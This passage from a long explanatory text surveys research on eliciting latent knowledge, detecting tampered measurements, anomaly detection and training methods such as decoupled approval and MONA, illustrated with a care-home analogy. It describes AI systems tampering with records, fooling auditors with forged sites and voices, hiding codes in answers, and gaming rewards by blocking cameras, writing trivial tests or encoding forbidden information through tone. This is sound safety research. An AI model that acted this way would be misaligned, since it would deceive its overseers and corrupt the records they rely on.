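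The builder's next idea, imitative generalization, is to have a computer search for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them best predict the footage. People would then use the improved picture to label difficult cases. But that picture may not include concepts like diamonds or robbers, so people could use it to predict every pixel and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there.

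An ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the problem of working out how the contents of an unfamiliar model correspond to the things people care about. They worry less about a neat mismatch, such as a model that describes atoms where we describe chairs, than about models that predict well in ways nobody has the language to describe. A care home predictor might forecast questionnaire answers from patterns in call-bell times, bed-sensor readings and staffing, with no single internal quantity that stands for pain. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

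All these attempts face the same problem. However people produce the labels, a reporter that imitates those people and their methods will fit the labels. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says, "We suspect you can't solve ELK just by getting better data", and adds that a solution would probably have to look inside the model.

### Penalties on the reporter

Regularization adds a penalty to the training objective for some feature of a model other than its accuracy. The two reporters are equally accurate on the training questions, so even a small penalty could steer training away from the human simulator if it penalizes the simulator more than the other reporter.

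A penalty on complexity may favour a direct translator over a human simulator when the predictor is small, but it can do the opposite when the predictor is large. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, but that model doesn't grow with the predictor. A direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, but the dictionary does grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human simulator always takes a million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The penalty would favour a direct translator that takes 100,000 parameters for a small predictor, but it would favour the human simulator if a far more intricate predictor needed a translator with ten million. A test on small systems would therefore look reassuring but be misleading about large ones.

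A penalty on computation time has a better chance of favoring an honest reporter. The human simulator has to compute what a person would infer, while the direct translator can reuse calculations that the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues reply that the training questions may not require much inference, and that neither reporter could answer really hard ones, such as what an encrypted message says. They consider this reply much weaker than their earlier ones, because someone might still design questions that take less computation to answer honestly than by simulating a person.

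Another penalty relies on the predictor computing the forecast footage last. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond, but a human simulator also needs the footage, since it might contain a clue. Training could therefore penalize reporters according to how much of the predictor's calculation they need before answering.

A careful thief could defeat this penalty on computation, and so could a careful care home manager. Suppose that at one in the morning the manager disconnects a resident's bed sensor and starts replaying old corridor footage. After that, no reviewer will believe that she fell, even if she does. The predictor may need much more calculation to work out whether she falls at three. A reporter that stops as soon as it can tell what the reviewer will believe answers "no fall" early, so it receives a smaller penalty than the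 direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues also consider testing whether a reporter works with many different predictors. A human simulator would, because it needs only their footage, and training could penalize reporters for that. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a suspect Chinese translator with a recording in Japanese. Someone who really translates will be lost, while someone who invents plausible sentences will carry on. The breaker responds with a human simulator that checks whether it is attached to the predictor it expects and produces nonsense if it isn't. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, such as a few physical laws that apply to an enormous number of atoms.

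The last penalty in the main text of their paper is for inconsistency. Developers could ask a reporter about two nearly identical nights, one with obvious tampering and one with tampering just too subtle to see. A reporter that describes tampering only on the first night looks suspicious. The breaker suggests that a bad reporter could learn to seem consistent on whatever checks people can apply, perhaps with less computation than honest translation requires. Christiano and colleagues admit that this objection is far from conclusive. By the end of the paper, they were no longer sure that ELK involved any fundamental difficulty, rather than a long series of technical ones.

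Developers could also study the predictor directly, without a reporter, as interpretability researchers do with neural networks. If one neuron tracked whether the diamond was present, they could look at it. They would have to make sure it didn't track whether a person would think the diamond was present, perhaps by studying its connections to other neurons. When the concept isn't localized like this, researchers need a rule for choosing among many possible readings of the network, and they again have to choose between a direct translator and a human simulator.

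### A reporter that flips coins

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its contest and awarded $274,000 for 56 of them, according to its *ELK prize results*. One popular idea compares two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator must give the same answers in both worlds, while a direct translator gives different ones. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes but the footage stays the same.

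However, a reporter can vary its answers without being honest, by using the many numbers in the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. Suppose a reviewer correctly believes that 40% of clean fall logs hide a fall. Over 100 nights with clean logs, a direct translator reports a fall on the 40 nights when someone fell. The random reporter also reports 40 falls, but on nights it picks at random, so it catches about 16 of the real ones and misses about 24. Its answers vary just as much and match the reviewer's expectations just as well. It is also simpler than direct translation whenever a human simulator is. The centre gave the best proposals of this kind an honorable mention, worth $1,000, but no full prize.

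Many contestants went further and rewarded reporters whose answers helped another AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers are much less useful, so this rules out the simplest kind of random answering. But a reporter could pass information in code through its choice of words, with "no fall" meaning one thing and "she did not fall" another. Developers could restrict it to yes or no and check that its answers agree with one another. To show that the proposal could still fail, the centre then had to suppose that the reporter hid a code in its answers to questions people can't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. It counted this as a substantive additional assumption about the world, and it awarded full prizes to proposals that forced it to make that assumption.

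### How much to ask of a solution

Some contestants suggested more sensors, or sensors that are harder to tamper with. The Alignment Research Center replied that it was interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. Christiano and colleagues would not rely on extra cameras, and they have the same doubt about sending a person to visit the vault and report what she finds. In the worst case, they write, the vault's AI incapacitates her and writes the report itself. Contest entries had to work even if nothing anyone did after the tampering revealed a problem.

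That picture is much too gloomy for an ordinary care home, where a daughter can visit and check her mother's hip. The standard makes sense only given the systems that Christiano and colleagues have in mind. They fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little warning or time to find another. A method that works in every case they can imagine would not depend on how capable the AI became. They also think testing ideas on paper is faster than building each one, and today's models may be too weak to show the failures they fear.

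The objection to this standard is that it rejects methods that would work. Astral Codex Ten warns that many of the breaker's moves will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre", and notes that the researchers admit this. On its website, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges the more serious problem that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. For example, a real predictor might have a simple internal signal for "someone fell" that a simple reporter could read. The breaker never has to estimate how likely a bad reporter is, so losing the game is weak evidence that a method would fail in practice.

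Christiano and colleagues don't rule out the optimistic view. They say optimists believe either that ELK will prove easy in practice or that we can manage with weaker systems whose work people can check. They would prefer not to depend on either being true. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

The worst-case standard is a poor test of whether a care home today should use a reporter, because one that exposes most hidden falls is worth having even if a superhuman manager could defeat it. The counterexamples are more useful as a guide to what to check. They suggest, for instance, that a reporter should be tested on staged nights that fooled the reviewers, and that success with a small predictor is weak evidence of success with a large one. Measuring how well reporters and similar detectors perform takes experiments such as those of Roger and colleagues.

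### Is the log clean for the normal reason?

In November 2022, Christiano described a different approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would look for the reason behind the predictor's forecast instead of training a reporter to answer questions. They would start with cases where they are sure that nobody tampered with anything and the diamond appeared on camera because it was there. They would then look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, of why it forecasts a diamond in those cases. When the predictor forecasts a diamond in a new case, they check whether the same explanation accounts for it.

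A diamond normally looks the same from one video frame to the next because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber matched the fake to the diamond. Even an atom-for-atom copy would not fit the normal explanation, since its atoms would be in the right places only because someone had put them there.

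A care home's log is normally empty because nobody fell, but it can also be empty because the manager deleted an entry. To catch the deletion, researchers would only need to detect that the log is empty for an unusual reason, without finding out how the predictor represents a fall. But an unusual reason can be harmless. If a resident spends the night at her daughter's house, her log is also empty for an unusual reason, and somebody would have to look into it. The method also requires a starting set of nights without hidden falls, and the falls missing from American nursing home records suggest that such a set would take work to assemble.

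Christiano listed three open problems: defining what counts as an explanation, using explanations to recognise unusual cases, and finding the explanations. He thought there was a good chance that the last was impossible. Xu, who also worked on the 2021 paper, discussed the approach in an interview with Filan (2023). The interview also covered the centre's attempt to formalize heuristic arguments, which make a mathematical result plausible without proving it. The centre hoped this work would supply the missing definition of an explanation.

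The centre has kept to this course. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, its executive director describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which the director considers less likely than not. The director gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant.

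In the same post, the author estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. So he doesn't claim that the worst case is likely, and he presents the centre's work as a backup in case simpler methods fail. He also thinks developers could fail to use those methods well enough even if they would work in principle. If the centre's bet is bad, he sees a significant chance that this will become clear within six to twelve months.

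## Tests of detecting false measurements from inside a model

The Alignment Research Center rejected a method whenever its researchers could imagine a case that defeated it. In 2023, Roger and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research instead tested simple detectors on four datasets, in which they had recorded which of the good-looking measurements were false. They measured how well the detectors could find the false ones from a language model's internal calculations.

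### What a detector has to learn from

In every collection, a language model reads a text that describes some actions and predicts whether each of several measurements will come out good or bad. In a care home, the text might be the manager's plan for the night, and the measurements might be the fall log, a bed sensor and the corridor camera. The detector must then judge whether the outcome these measurements stand for, such as nobody falling, really happened.

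The trusted set contains cases simple enough for overseers to be sure that no tampering took place, so the measurements always match the outcome. The untrusted set is larger and harder, and some of its cases involve tampering, but the overseers don't know which. Every measurement is good in both real and fake positives, but the outcome is good only in real positives. Developers could end up with two such sets by first training a system to imitate people, whose actions they understand, and then using reinforcement learning, which makes the system's behaviour harder to follow.

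The task is hard because the overseers have no confirmed fake positives to learn from. Roger and colleagues kept them out of the trusted set because identifying them would take a further check, and they want detectors that still work when a system can get past that check as well.

A detector's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Suppose a detector gives three accurately recorded nights 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two nights with hidden falls 0.5 and 0.1. The accurately recorded night has the higher rating in five of the six pairs, so the detector scores 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate fakes above real positives.

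The measure excludes cases where the measurements look bad although the outcome is good. Roger and colleagues worry less about these, because penalizing them encourages a system to do work that is good and also looks good. The pressure to look good can still cause harm, as with the carer who wakes residents every hour to sign a sheet.

The researchers also trained detectors on the true outcomes, which real developers would not have, to estimate the best score anyone could expect. Other detectors can be judged by how close they come to that score without this information.

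### Robbers, auditors and faulty programs

The diamond collection turns the guarded vault from *Eliciting latent knowledge* into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and then a "robber" change the list or other parts of the program, and the diamond is safe if it is still in the list at the end. The program then prints three measurements: the highest shine of any object in the vault, the highest hardness, and a description of the contents that should include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the other two measurements to always report a diamond. The robber then takes the real diamond, and the printed results stay the same.

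Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates for such actions, which never lead to good measurements without a diamond, and 76 hard ones, which can. A program combines one to four protector actions with three to five robber actions. The 5,000 trusted programs use only easy templates, and the diamond survives in half of them. The 20,000 untrusted programs mix easy and hard templates, with these results:

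| Measurements | Diamond | Untrusted programs |
|---|---|---|
| All good | Still there (real positive) | 8,000 |
| All good | Gone (fake positive) | 2,000 |
| All bad | Gone | 7,000 |
| Some good, some bad | – | 3,000 |

An overseer who sees three good measurements on an untrusted program should therefore give it a one in five chance of being a fake. For the final scoring, the researchers raised the share of fake positives from 10% to 40% so they had enough to compare. They also made eight versions of the collection, each missing a random quarter of the hard actions.

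The second collection is closer to a care home inspection. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline, after which an auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank, and contacts some customers from the AI's transaction records. GPT-4 then judged what each check would show and whether the money would really be in the account. In one fake positive, the AI has two months to make $5 billion and decides to fool the auditor instead. It forges the bank's website, sends the auditor a convincing email with the new address, and invents trading partners for its false transactions. It also prepares a different synthetic voice for each partner in case the auditor calls.

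The forged website and transactions are tampering, but the voices are closer to staging. The auditor makes a real phone call and could keep a genuine recording of it, much as Rossel's photographs of Theresienstadt were genuine. A care home manager could do the same by impersonating residents' relatives when an inspector phones them.

Roger and colleagues deliberately made the stories difficult. Some of the AIs earn real money by hacking or forgery, so a detector can't succeed just by spotting criminal-sounding plans. In other stories, hackers try to make a successful AI look as if it had failed. The trusted stories all use very simple English, so they are a poor sample of the rest. The task is easier than a real audit in one way, because the AI usually explains its scheme in the text that the detector reads, whereas a real staff rota would not include the manager's reasons for it.

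The other two collections resemble tampering less closely. One pairs texts with rules for rewriting them. If the last rule applies, the rewritten text should express joy, contain predictions and refer to a film, and the measurements test for these three features. Other rules can add similar features by themselves, which produces a fake positive. Roger and colleagues call this set-up "very artificial and convoluted".

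The last collection asks whether a short program is correct, with its test results as the measurements. In one fake positive, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead, and passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nobody altered the tests, and this collection doesn't fit the paper's definition of measurement tampering, which requires measurements robust enough that they would not all fail together by chance.

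### Five ways to read the model

The researchers first gave existing language models extra training, called fine-tuning, to predict each measurement and whether all of them would be good. The models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. As with the vault's predictor, the hope is that the model computes whether the diamond is still there, and that a detector can find this intermediate result.

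Four of the five detectors use a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers at one point inside the model. The probe doesn't change the model. The probes differ in the examples researchers use to set their weights.

The most obvious probe learns to separate good outcomes from bad ones on the trusted set. Like a reporter, it can be a direct translator or a human simulator, because "nobody fell" and "the records look clean" are true of the same trusted nights.

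Another approach trains a probe to detect tampering using nights when the instruments disagree. If the fall log records no falls but the bed sensor shows an empty bed and the camera shows a resident on the floor, someone has probably interfered with the log. Researchers train the probe to tell such nights from trusted ones, then apply it to nights when every measurement is good. This works if successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the model. Roger and colleagues think this is plausible because a failed attempt to tamper with several instruments will often leave them inconsistent, whereas a failed attempt to prevent falls leads to falls that every instrument records.

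A third kind of probe, used in "dirtiness probing", measures how unusual a case is. It learns to tell trusted cases from untrusted ones when every measurement is good. The untrusted cases include both real and fake positives, so a probe that did this perfectly would be useless for telling real positives from fake ones. The method relies on fake positives being more unusual than real ones, so that the probe is more confident that they are untrusted.

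Probing after concept erasure is meant to stop a probe from learning whether the records look clean. The researchers take the model's average internal state over untrusted cases where every measurement is good, and subtract the average over untrusted cases where at least one is bad. They scale the difference to length 1 to get a direction, n. They then replace each internal state z with z − (z · n)n, which removes its component along n. A probe fitted to the trusted set can then use only what is left, which may include whether anyone fell.

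The fifth detector, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the model instead of adding a probe. The model keeps learning to predict each measurement on all the data. It also learns to predict whether all the measurements will be good, but this training leaves out untrusted cases where they all were. Only those cases could teach the model that tampering leads to an all-good result. If the training works as intended, this second prediction will depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering.

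Roger and colleagues compare these detectors with two simple baselines. One fine-tunes a fresh model on the trusted set alone. The other uses the original predictor's confidence that all measurements will be good, which may be lower for fakes.

### How well the detectors did

Four techniques beat the baselines on the diamond programs. With the 350-million-parameter model, the evidence probe scored 0.93, the unusualness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Roger and colleagues describe the remaining gap inconsistently. They write in their results section that none of these methods comes close to the ceiling, but in their summary table that four do, and in their discussion that some almost match it. None of these statements alone is enough to justify citing the diamond result as a solved problem or as a failure.

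A detector with a score of 0.93 also makes more errors than the score might suggest. Someone has to choose a cut-off and reject every record below it. Roger and colleagues chose theirs without any true labels, by fitting two bell curves to the records' scores and aiming to let through 5% of the fakes. The evidence probe let through 3.8%. But a strict cut-off also rejects honest records. If the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with a score of 0.93 that let through 5% of fakes would reject about a third of the real positives. Among 1,000 clean fall logs, 200 of which hid a fall, it would catch 190 of the fakes but also reject about 260 honest logs. Developers might accept that loss when choosing training examples, but an inspector could hardly accept wrongly accusing a third of honest homes.

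Two further tests give mixed evidence on whether the detectors would work elsewhere. The detectors did about as well on programs that used actions missing from their training. Their scores also barely changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and common words with arbitrary letters. This suggests that the models relied mainly on patterns in the generated programs and little on their knowledge of Python, and real records may not have such regular patterns.

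On the stories, the evidence probe did best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did badly. Some detectors fitted to the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so the patterns they had learned from the simple stories were misleading on the hard ones. On an easier version of the stories, the evidence and unusualness probes found almost all the fakes.

In a less realistic version, the researchers added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's checks would be inconsistent and whether the auditor would find signs of tampering. The evidence probe then failed, apparently because it had learned to predict whether the auditor would notice tampering. A care home inspector who relied on such a probe would catch only clumsy cover-ups. Some versions of the method reached 0.9 to 0.95 when the researchers trained a whole model to spot evidence of tampering without first training it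 to predict the measurements.

The evidence probe also beat the baselines on the rewritten texts but did not come near the ceiling. On the faulty programs, no technique did significantly better than the simplest baselines, and the gap to the ceiling stayed large. The measurements were hard to predict in both collections, and neither included failed tampering that left strong evidence. An ordinary bug often makes a program pass some tests and fail others, so disagreement between tests is little help in determining why a program passed them all.

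Roger and colleagues don't know whether these failures come from weak methods or from unrealistic data, but they expect their techniques to fail seriously in some of the cases that matter most. They stress that no AI system with something to gain produced the tampering, and that nobody tried to evade the detectors. A system trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

### Measurements that wellbeing does not supply

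Roger and colleagues think detecting measurement tampering would be enough to oversee many tasks, even for quite powerful systems. Their example is an AI that runs a power plant and might trade electricity instead of generating it, or hack the meters. Overseers could learn most of what they need from concrete results that appear within about a week, provided the AI hasn't tampered with the measurements. A published objection is that nobody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people will want AI to do.

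Falls in a care home pass this test fairly well, because a fall is a definite event with immediate effects, and several instruments can register it. If the instruments disagree, someone should find out why.

Loneliness doesn't pass this test, because a lonely resident may eat well, join the singing and say on a questionnaire that she is content. Every measurement is then good, and there is no tampering to detect. A contented resident may also sleep badly and skip the singing. Her measurements then disagree for innocent reasons, and a probe trained on such disagreements would probably learn about ordinary variation in residents' days. The collection of faulty programs, on which every detector failed, presents the same difficulty. Pain is an intermediate case. Staff can observe a resident's movements and requests for medicine, but these are much weaker evidence of pain than a bed sensor's record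 is of a fall.

Even for falls, a manager that runs all the instruments can tamper with them together, and the evidence probe needs examples where it tampered with only some of them. Roger and colleagues expect such examples to be scarce, because a system has a strong incentive to avoid leaving them. They suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering themselves, or that developers could reward a copy of the system for tampering in a safe environment.

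People other than the manager may also interfere with the measurements. A carer may unplug a bed sensor that keeps raising false alarms, and a resident may turn a camera to the wall. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence-based approach can't handle tampering by others, because it can't tell whether the system protected the measurements or the attack succeeded.

### Alice, Bob and the second model

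The evidence probe needs several measurements that can contradict one another, while mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano's search for forecasts made for an unusual reason, needs only trusted cases. The most thorough tests of anomaly detection come from EleutherAI, an AI research group that published experiments on "quirky" language models in December 2023.

The researchers trained a model to answer questions correctly when a prompt began with "Alice", and by an unreliable rule that was sometimes right, but only for bad reasons, when it began with "Bob". They trained detectors only on easy questions answered in Alice's way, and tested them on hard questions answered in either way. The detectors scored 0.95 on average across all the question sets, and about 0.99 on those where the model had learned the difference between the two ways of answering well.

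These results were less impressive than they looked, because a detector could succeed just by responding to the word "Bob". When EleutherAI replaced the two names with many Alice-like and Bob-like ones, and tested the detectors only on new names, the task became harder on some question sets. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names of each kind and compared two language models of similar size, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama.

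That detector had the advantage of access to the whole batch of unlabeled test cases before scoring any of them, as an inspector could have with six months of old logs. Detectors that had to score each case as it arrived averaged at most 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. One of these measured how far the model's internal state was from its average on the trusted cases, allowing for how much those cases vary. Catching a hidden fall the first time requires this harder, case-by-case detection.

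Detector scores also varied widely by subject. On arithmetic, the best detectors had perfect or near-perfect scores with both models. On the five other kinds of question in the breakdown, detectors for Llama did little better than chance on average. Llama had not properly learned Bob's rule on three of them, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule for questions about city populations, but the average score there was still only 0.49, compared with 0.91 for Mistral. Most detectors failed with both models on the sentiment task, which involves judging whether a text is positive or negative.

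Johnston and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how far apart the model's internal states were for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. Where the two groups overlapped heavily, no detector did well. An overseer can't check this in advance, because measuring the distance takes labelled examples of the behaviour. Running several detectors has limited benefit because most of them succeeded and failed on the same cases. The scores of two detectors that used the model's internal states in different ways had a correlation of 0.97.

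In an undated update, EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging because a model could evidently develop important unusual behaviour that EleutherAI's methods would not reliably detect. It said it was giving the work lower priority. Two models are too few to show that detection gets harder as models improve. Johnston and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful and think such detectors may be useful where a missed case does little harm. Their models answered by a bad rule but did not falsify records. The researchers also did not run their detectors on the 2023 collections, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

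### Test models that give in too easily

Other researchers have trained models to conceal information so that they can test ways of extracting it. Neither the vault programs nor the quirky models involve deliberate concealment by the system. Researchers call a deliberately flawed model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier model organisms, which are models built to hide knowledge, were often too easy to be a fair test. If almost any questioning gets a model to reveal what it knows, a method's success shows only that the model hid its knowledge poorly. A method's failure can be just as uninformative, because the model may have lost the knowledge it was supposed to hide.

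They propose that a useful test model should withhold information only when its overseer would be unlikely to find out otherwise, keep withholding it under pressure, and still demonstrably have it. In their test, the models look for flaws in computer code on behalf of a weaker overseer, and each earlier design failed at least one requirement. Their own model was much better at withholding information, although the flaws it left out of its reports still appeared in its written reasoning, which the overseer couldn't see. They don't claim it would resist every method. They had designed it with many of the tests in mind, and it stopped withholding information when they applied some of them for longer.

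This casts doubt on several encouraging recent results. Finke and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues that recovered almost all the hidden ability of some test models, but those models had not learned to resist. They also cite Casademunt and colleagues, who recommend studying language models that censor certain topics, because those models withhold real knowledge that no researcher had to plant.

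The same doubt applies to the 0.93 on the diamond programs. The probe got that score on a model that had no reason to conceal anything, so we can't infer from it how well a probe would work on a manager trying to protect its rating. The three requirements carry over well to a simulated care home. A suitable test manager would leave a fall out of the log only on nights when the inspector had no other way to learn of it, and would keep denying the fall when asked. If it still sent a carer to the resident's room, the researchers could tell that it knew about the fall.

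## Training methods that remove the gain from false inputs

The manager still gains from every false record a detector misses. Developers can also change the training so that a false record earns nothing, even if nobody notices it. Lang and colleagues tested one such change, correcting for the evaluator's blind spots, but it requires knowing what the evaluator believes. Two other methods rely on approval, an overseer's rating of a proposed action based on the consequences she foresees. For example, she rates the plan to put a second carer on nights without waiting for the fall log.

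### Rating one action while taking another

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each rating to the action the manager has just taken, so if that action inflates the rating, training rewards the inflation. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, avoid this by having the evaluator rate a different action from the one taken.

They start from an impractical version, in which the manager describes each action to a person and waits for her rating before doing anything. If it proposes to doctor the log, the rating arrives before the doctoring can affect it. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait:

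1. The manager draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It carries out the first action.
3. The overseer rates the second, as something to do in the situation the manager faced.
4. Training makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the rating that arrives.

The first action may corrupt that rating, but training credits the rating to the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resident has fallen and the manager can either record the fall, which the overseer rates 1, or delete the entry, which she rates 0. Deleting the entry also breaks the rating form, which adds 5 points to any rating. In ordinary training the manager receives 1 for recording and 5 for deleting, so it learns to delete. Under decoupled approval, the manager draws the action it takes separately from the action it asks the overseer to rate. If it is equally likely to take either action,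 the broken form adds 2.5 points on average to the rating of each. Recording then averages 3.5 and deleting averages 2.5, so the manager learns to record. Even if the overseer saw no harm in deleting and rated both actions 1, both would average 3.5, and training would not favour deletion.

The received rating is δ(s, k) + c, where δ(s, k) is the honest rating of the queried action k in situation s, and c is the corruption that the executed action causes. Each training step changes the policy's parameters by α(δ(s, k) + c)∇log π(k | s), where α is the step size and π(k | s) is the probability that the policy chooses k. Because the manager draws k independently of the executed action, the average of c∇log π(k | s) is the average of c multiplied by the average of ∇log π(k | s), which is zero. The average step is therefore the same as with honest ratings, although individual steps are noisier.

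The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the manager asks about. That fails if the manager sends the overseer an essay on the merits of deleting entries, because the essay raises her rating of deletion but not of other actions. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It also fails if the manager replaces every rating with the same number, which leaves nothing to learn from. The proof also assumes that the overseer foresees consequences accurately.

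Their main test was a 3D game in which an avatar collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the round. The game stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the avatar can push or throw. The researchers counted a round as tampering if the stored rating ever differed from the true one by more than 10 points.

| Training method | Rounds with tampering | Average true score |
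|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with ratings stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with ratings out of the avatar's reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The avatar in the second row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was probably accidental. The two approval rows show results from the better of two learning algorithms. With the other, tampering fell only from 26% to 12%.

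Most of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. An avatar that maximizes the rating of its next action has no reason to seek out the blocks, and Uesato and colleagues saw it tamper only when the blocks lay in its path. Decoupling dealt with those remaining cases. A care home manager would have far more opportunities to tamper, since it handles the records every night.

These 2020 results show that decoupling works when approval is good. They don't show how hard it is to give good approval, because the approval came from a program that had already learned the game from the true scores. A person would have to rate actions that nobody took, which is harder than judging events she can watch.

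### Short horizons and an overseer's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, concentrate on tricks that need several steps. Blocking a camera earns nothing by itself, and pays only because of what the system does afterwards. Ordinary training makes such preparation worthwhile, because it credits each action with the rewards that follow later. It looks for the action a in situation s that maximizes

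r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops the later rewards and looks for the action that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Using causal diagrams like those that Everitt and colleagues drew for input tampering, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making a bad plan sound good.

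Their simplest test, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera looks along the bottom row towards the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and a round lasts at most 50 steps. The round ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box per round. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. The step penalty is at most 0.5 per round, so the agent scores higher by taking the extra steps to push in the second box. The designers' own scoring, which the agent never receives, gives −1 for the second box.

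*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact rates from the original researchers' released data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the full training, so this is not an independent replication.

The approval was perfect because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the task as they wanted. They also tested worse approval, using an exact planning method and varying how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With more noise, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task reliably, and looking further ahead made camera-blocking more likely. Even with a lot of noise, some number of steps gave good performance without any blocking. With no approval, the agent needed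 to look further ahead to learn the task, but it blocked the camera less than an agent with very noisy approval did.

Choosing that horizon is harder for a real system than for a toy game. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons became safe. They could see this because they knew the trick, but developers of a real system would have to guess how many steps an unknown trick takes.

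In another run, MONA training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop. This suggests that MONA removes the reward for blocking the camera and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the trick.

Two further tests used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much they covered. Ordinary training eventually led the model to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts lists, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model got lower measured scores but wrote better programs. A care home manager that designs its own questionnaire could inflate its score in the same way as the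 ordinarily trained model, by asking residents only whether they had breakfast.

In the other test, the model summarized loan applications and then decided on each from its own summary. In the generated data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The researchers penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary and to use it in the decision. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

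### Why approval can't wait for results

If the overseer sees how an action turns out before she approves it, the model can again gain by manipulating that outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this on the loan task. A copy of the model that was no longer learning made the decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as approval of the summary. The model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy towards the rewarded decision, so nationality affected the outcome again. Training still covered only one step, but the approval for the summary now depended on the decision that followed it.

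The same thing would happen in the care home if the overseer approved a staffing plan only after reading the month's fall log. She would rank neglect with falls left out of the log above good care with an accurate log, as the evaluator's score did in the earlier worked example. Her approval would then add a step to ordinary training without changing what it rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues order the ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. In the version they expect to be right most often, she estimates how useful the action will be if the system carries on, without seeing what it does next. She could also delegate the estimate to a prediction market, but traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, predict a high reward, and so raise the approval without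 telling her why. In the version that depends most on results, she lets the system finish and rewards the final result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Training on advance approval instead of results can miss good strategies, because people can't approve in advance of a strategy they don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They proposed it for much more capable systems, whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

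The rule against using results applies only to the action under review. An overseer can still learn, from other homes with trustworthy records, how often residents fall when one carer covers a whole floor. She can use that knowledge to judge the next plan without waiting to see this manager's log.

### Approval that a model has to learn

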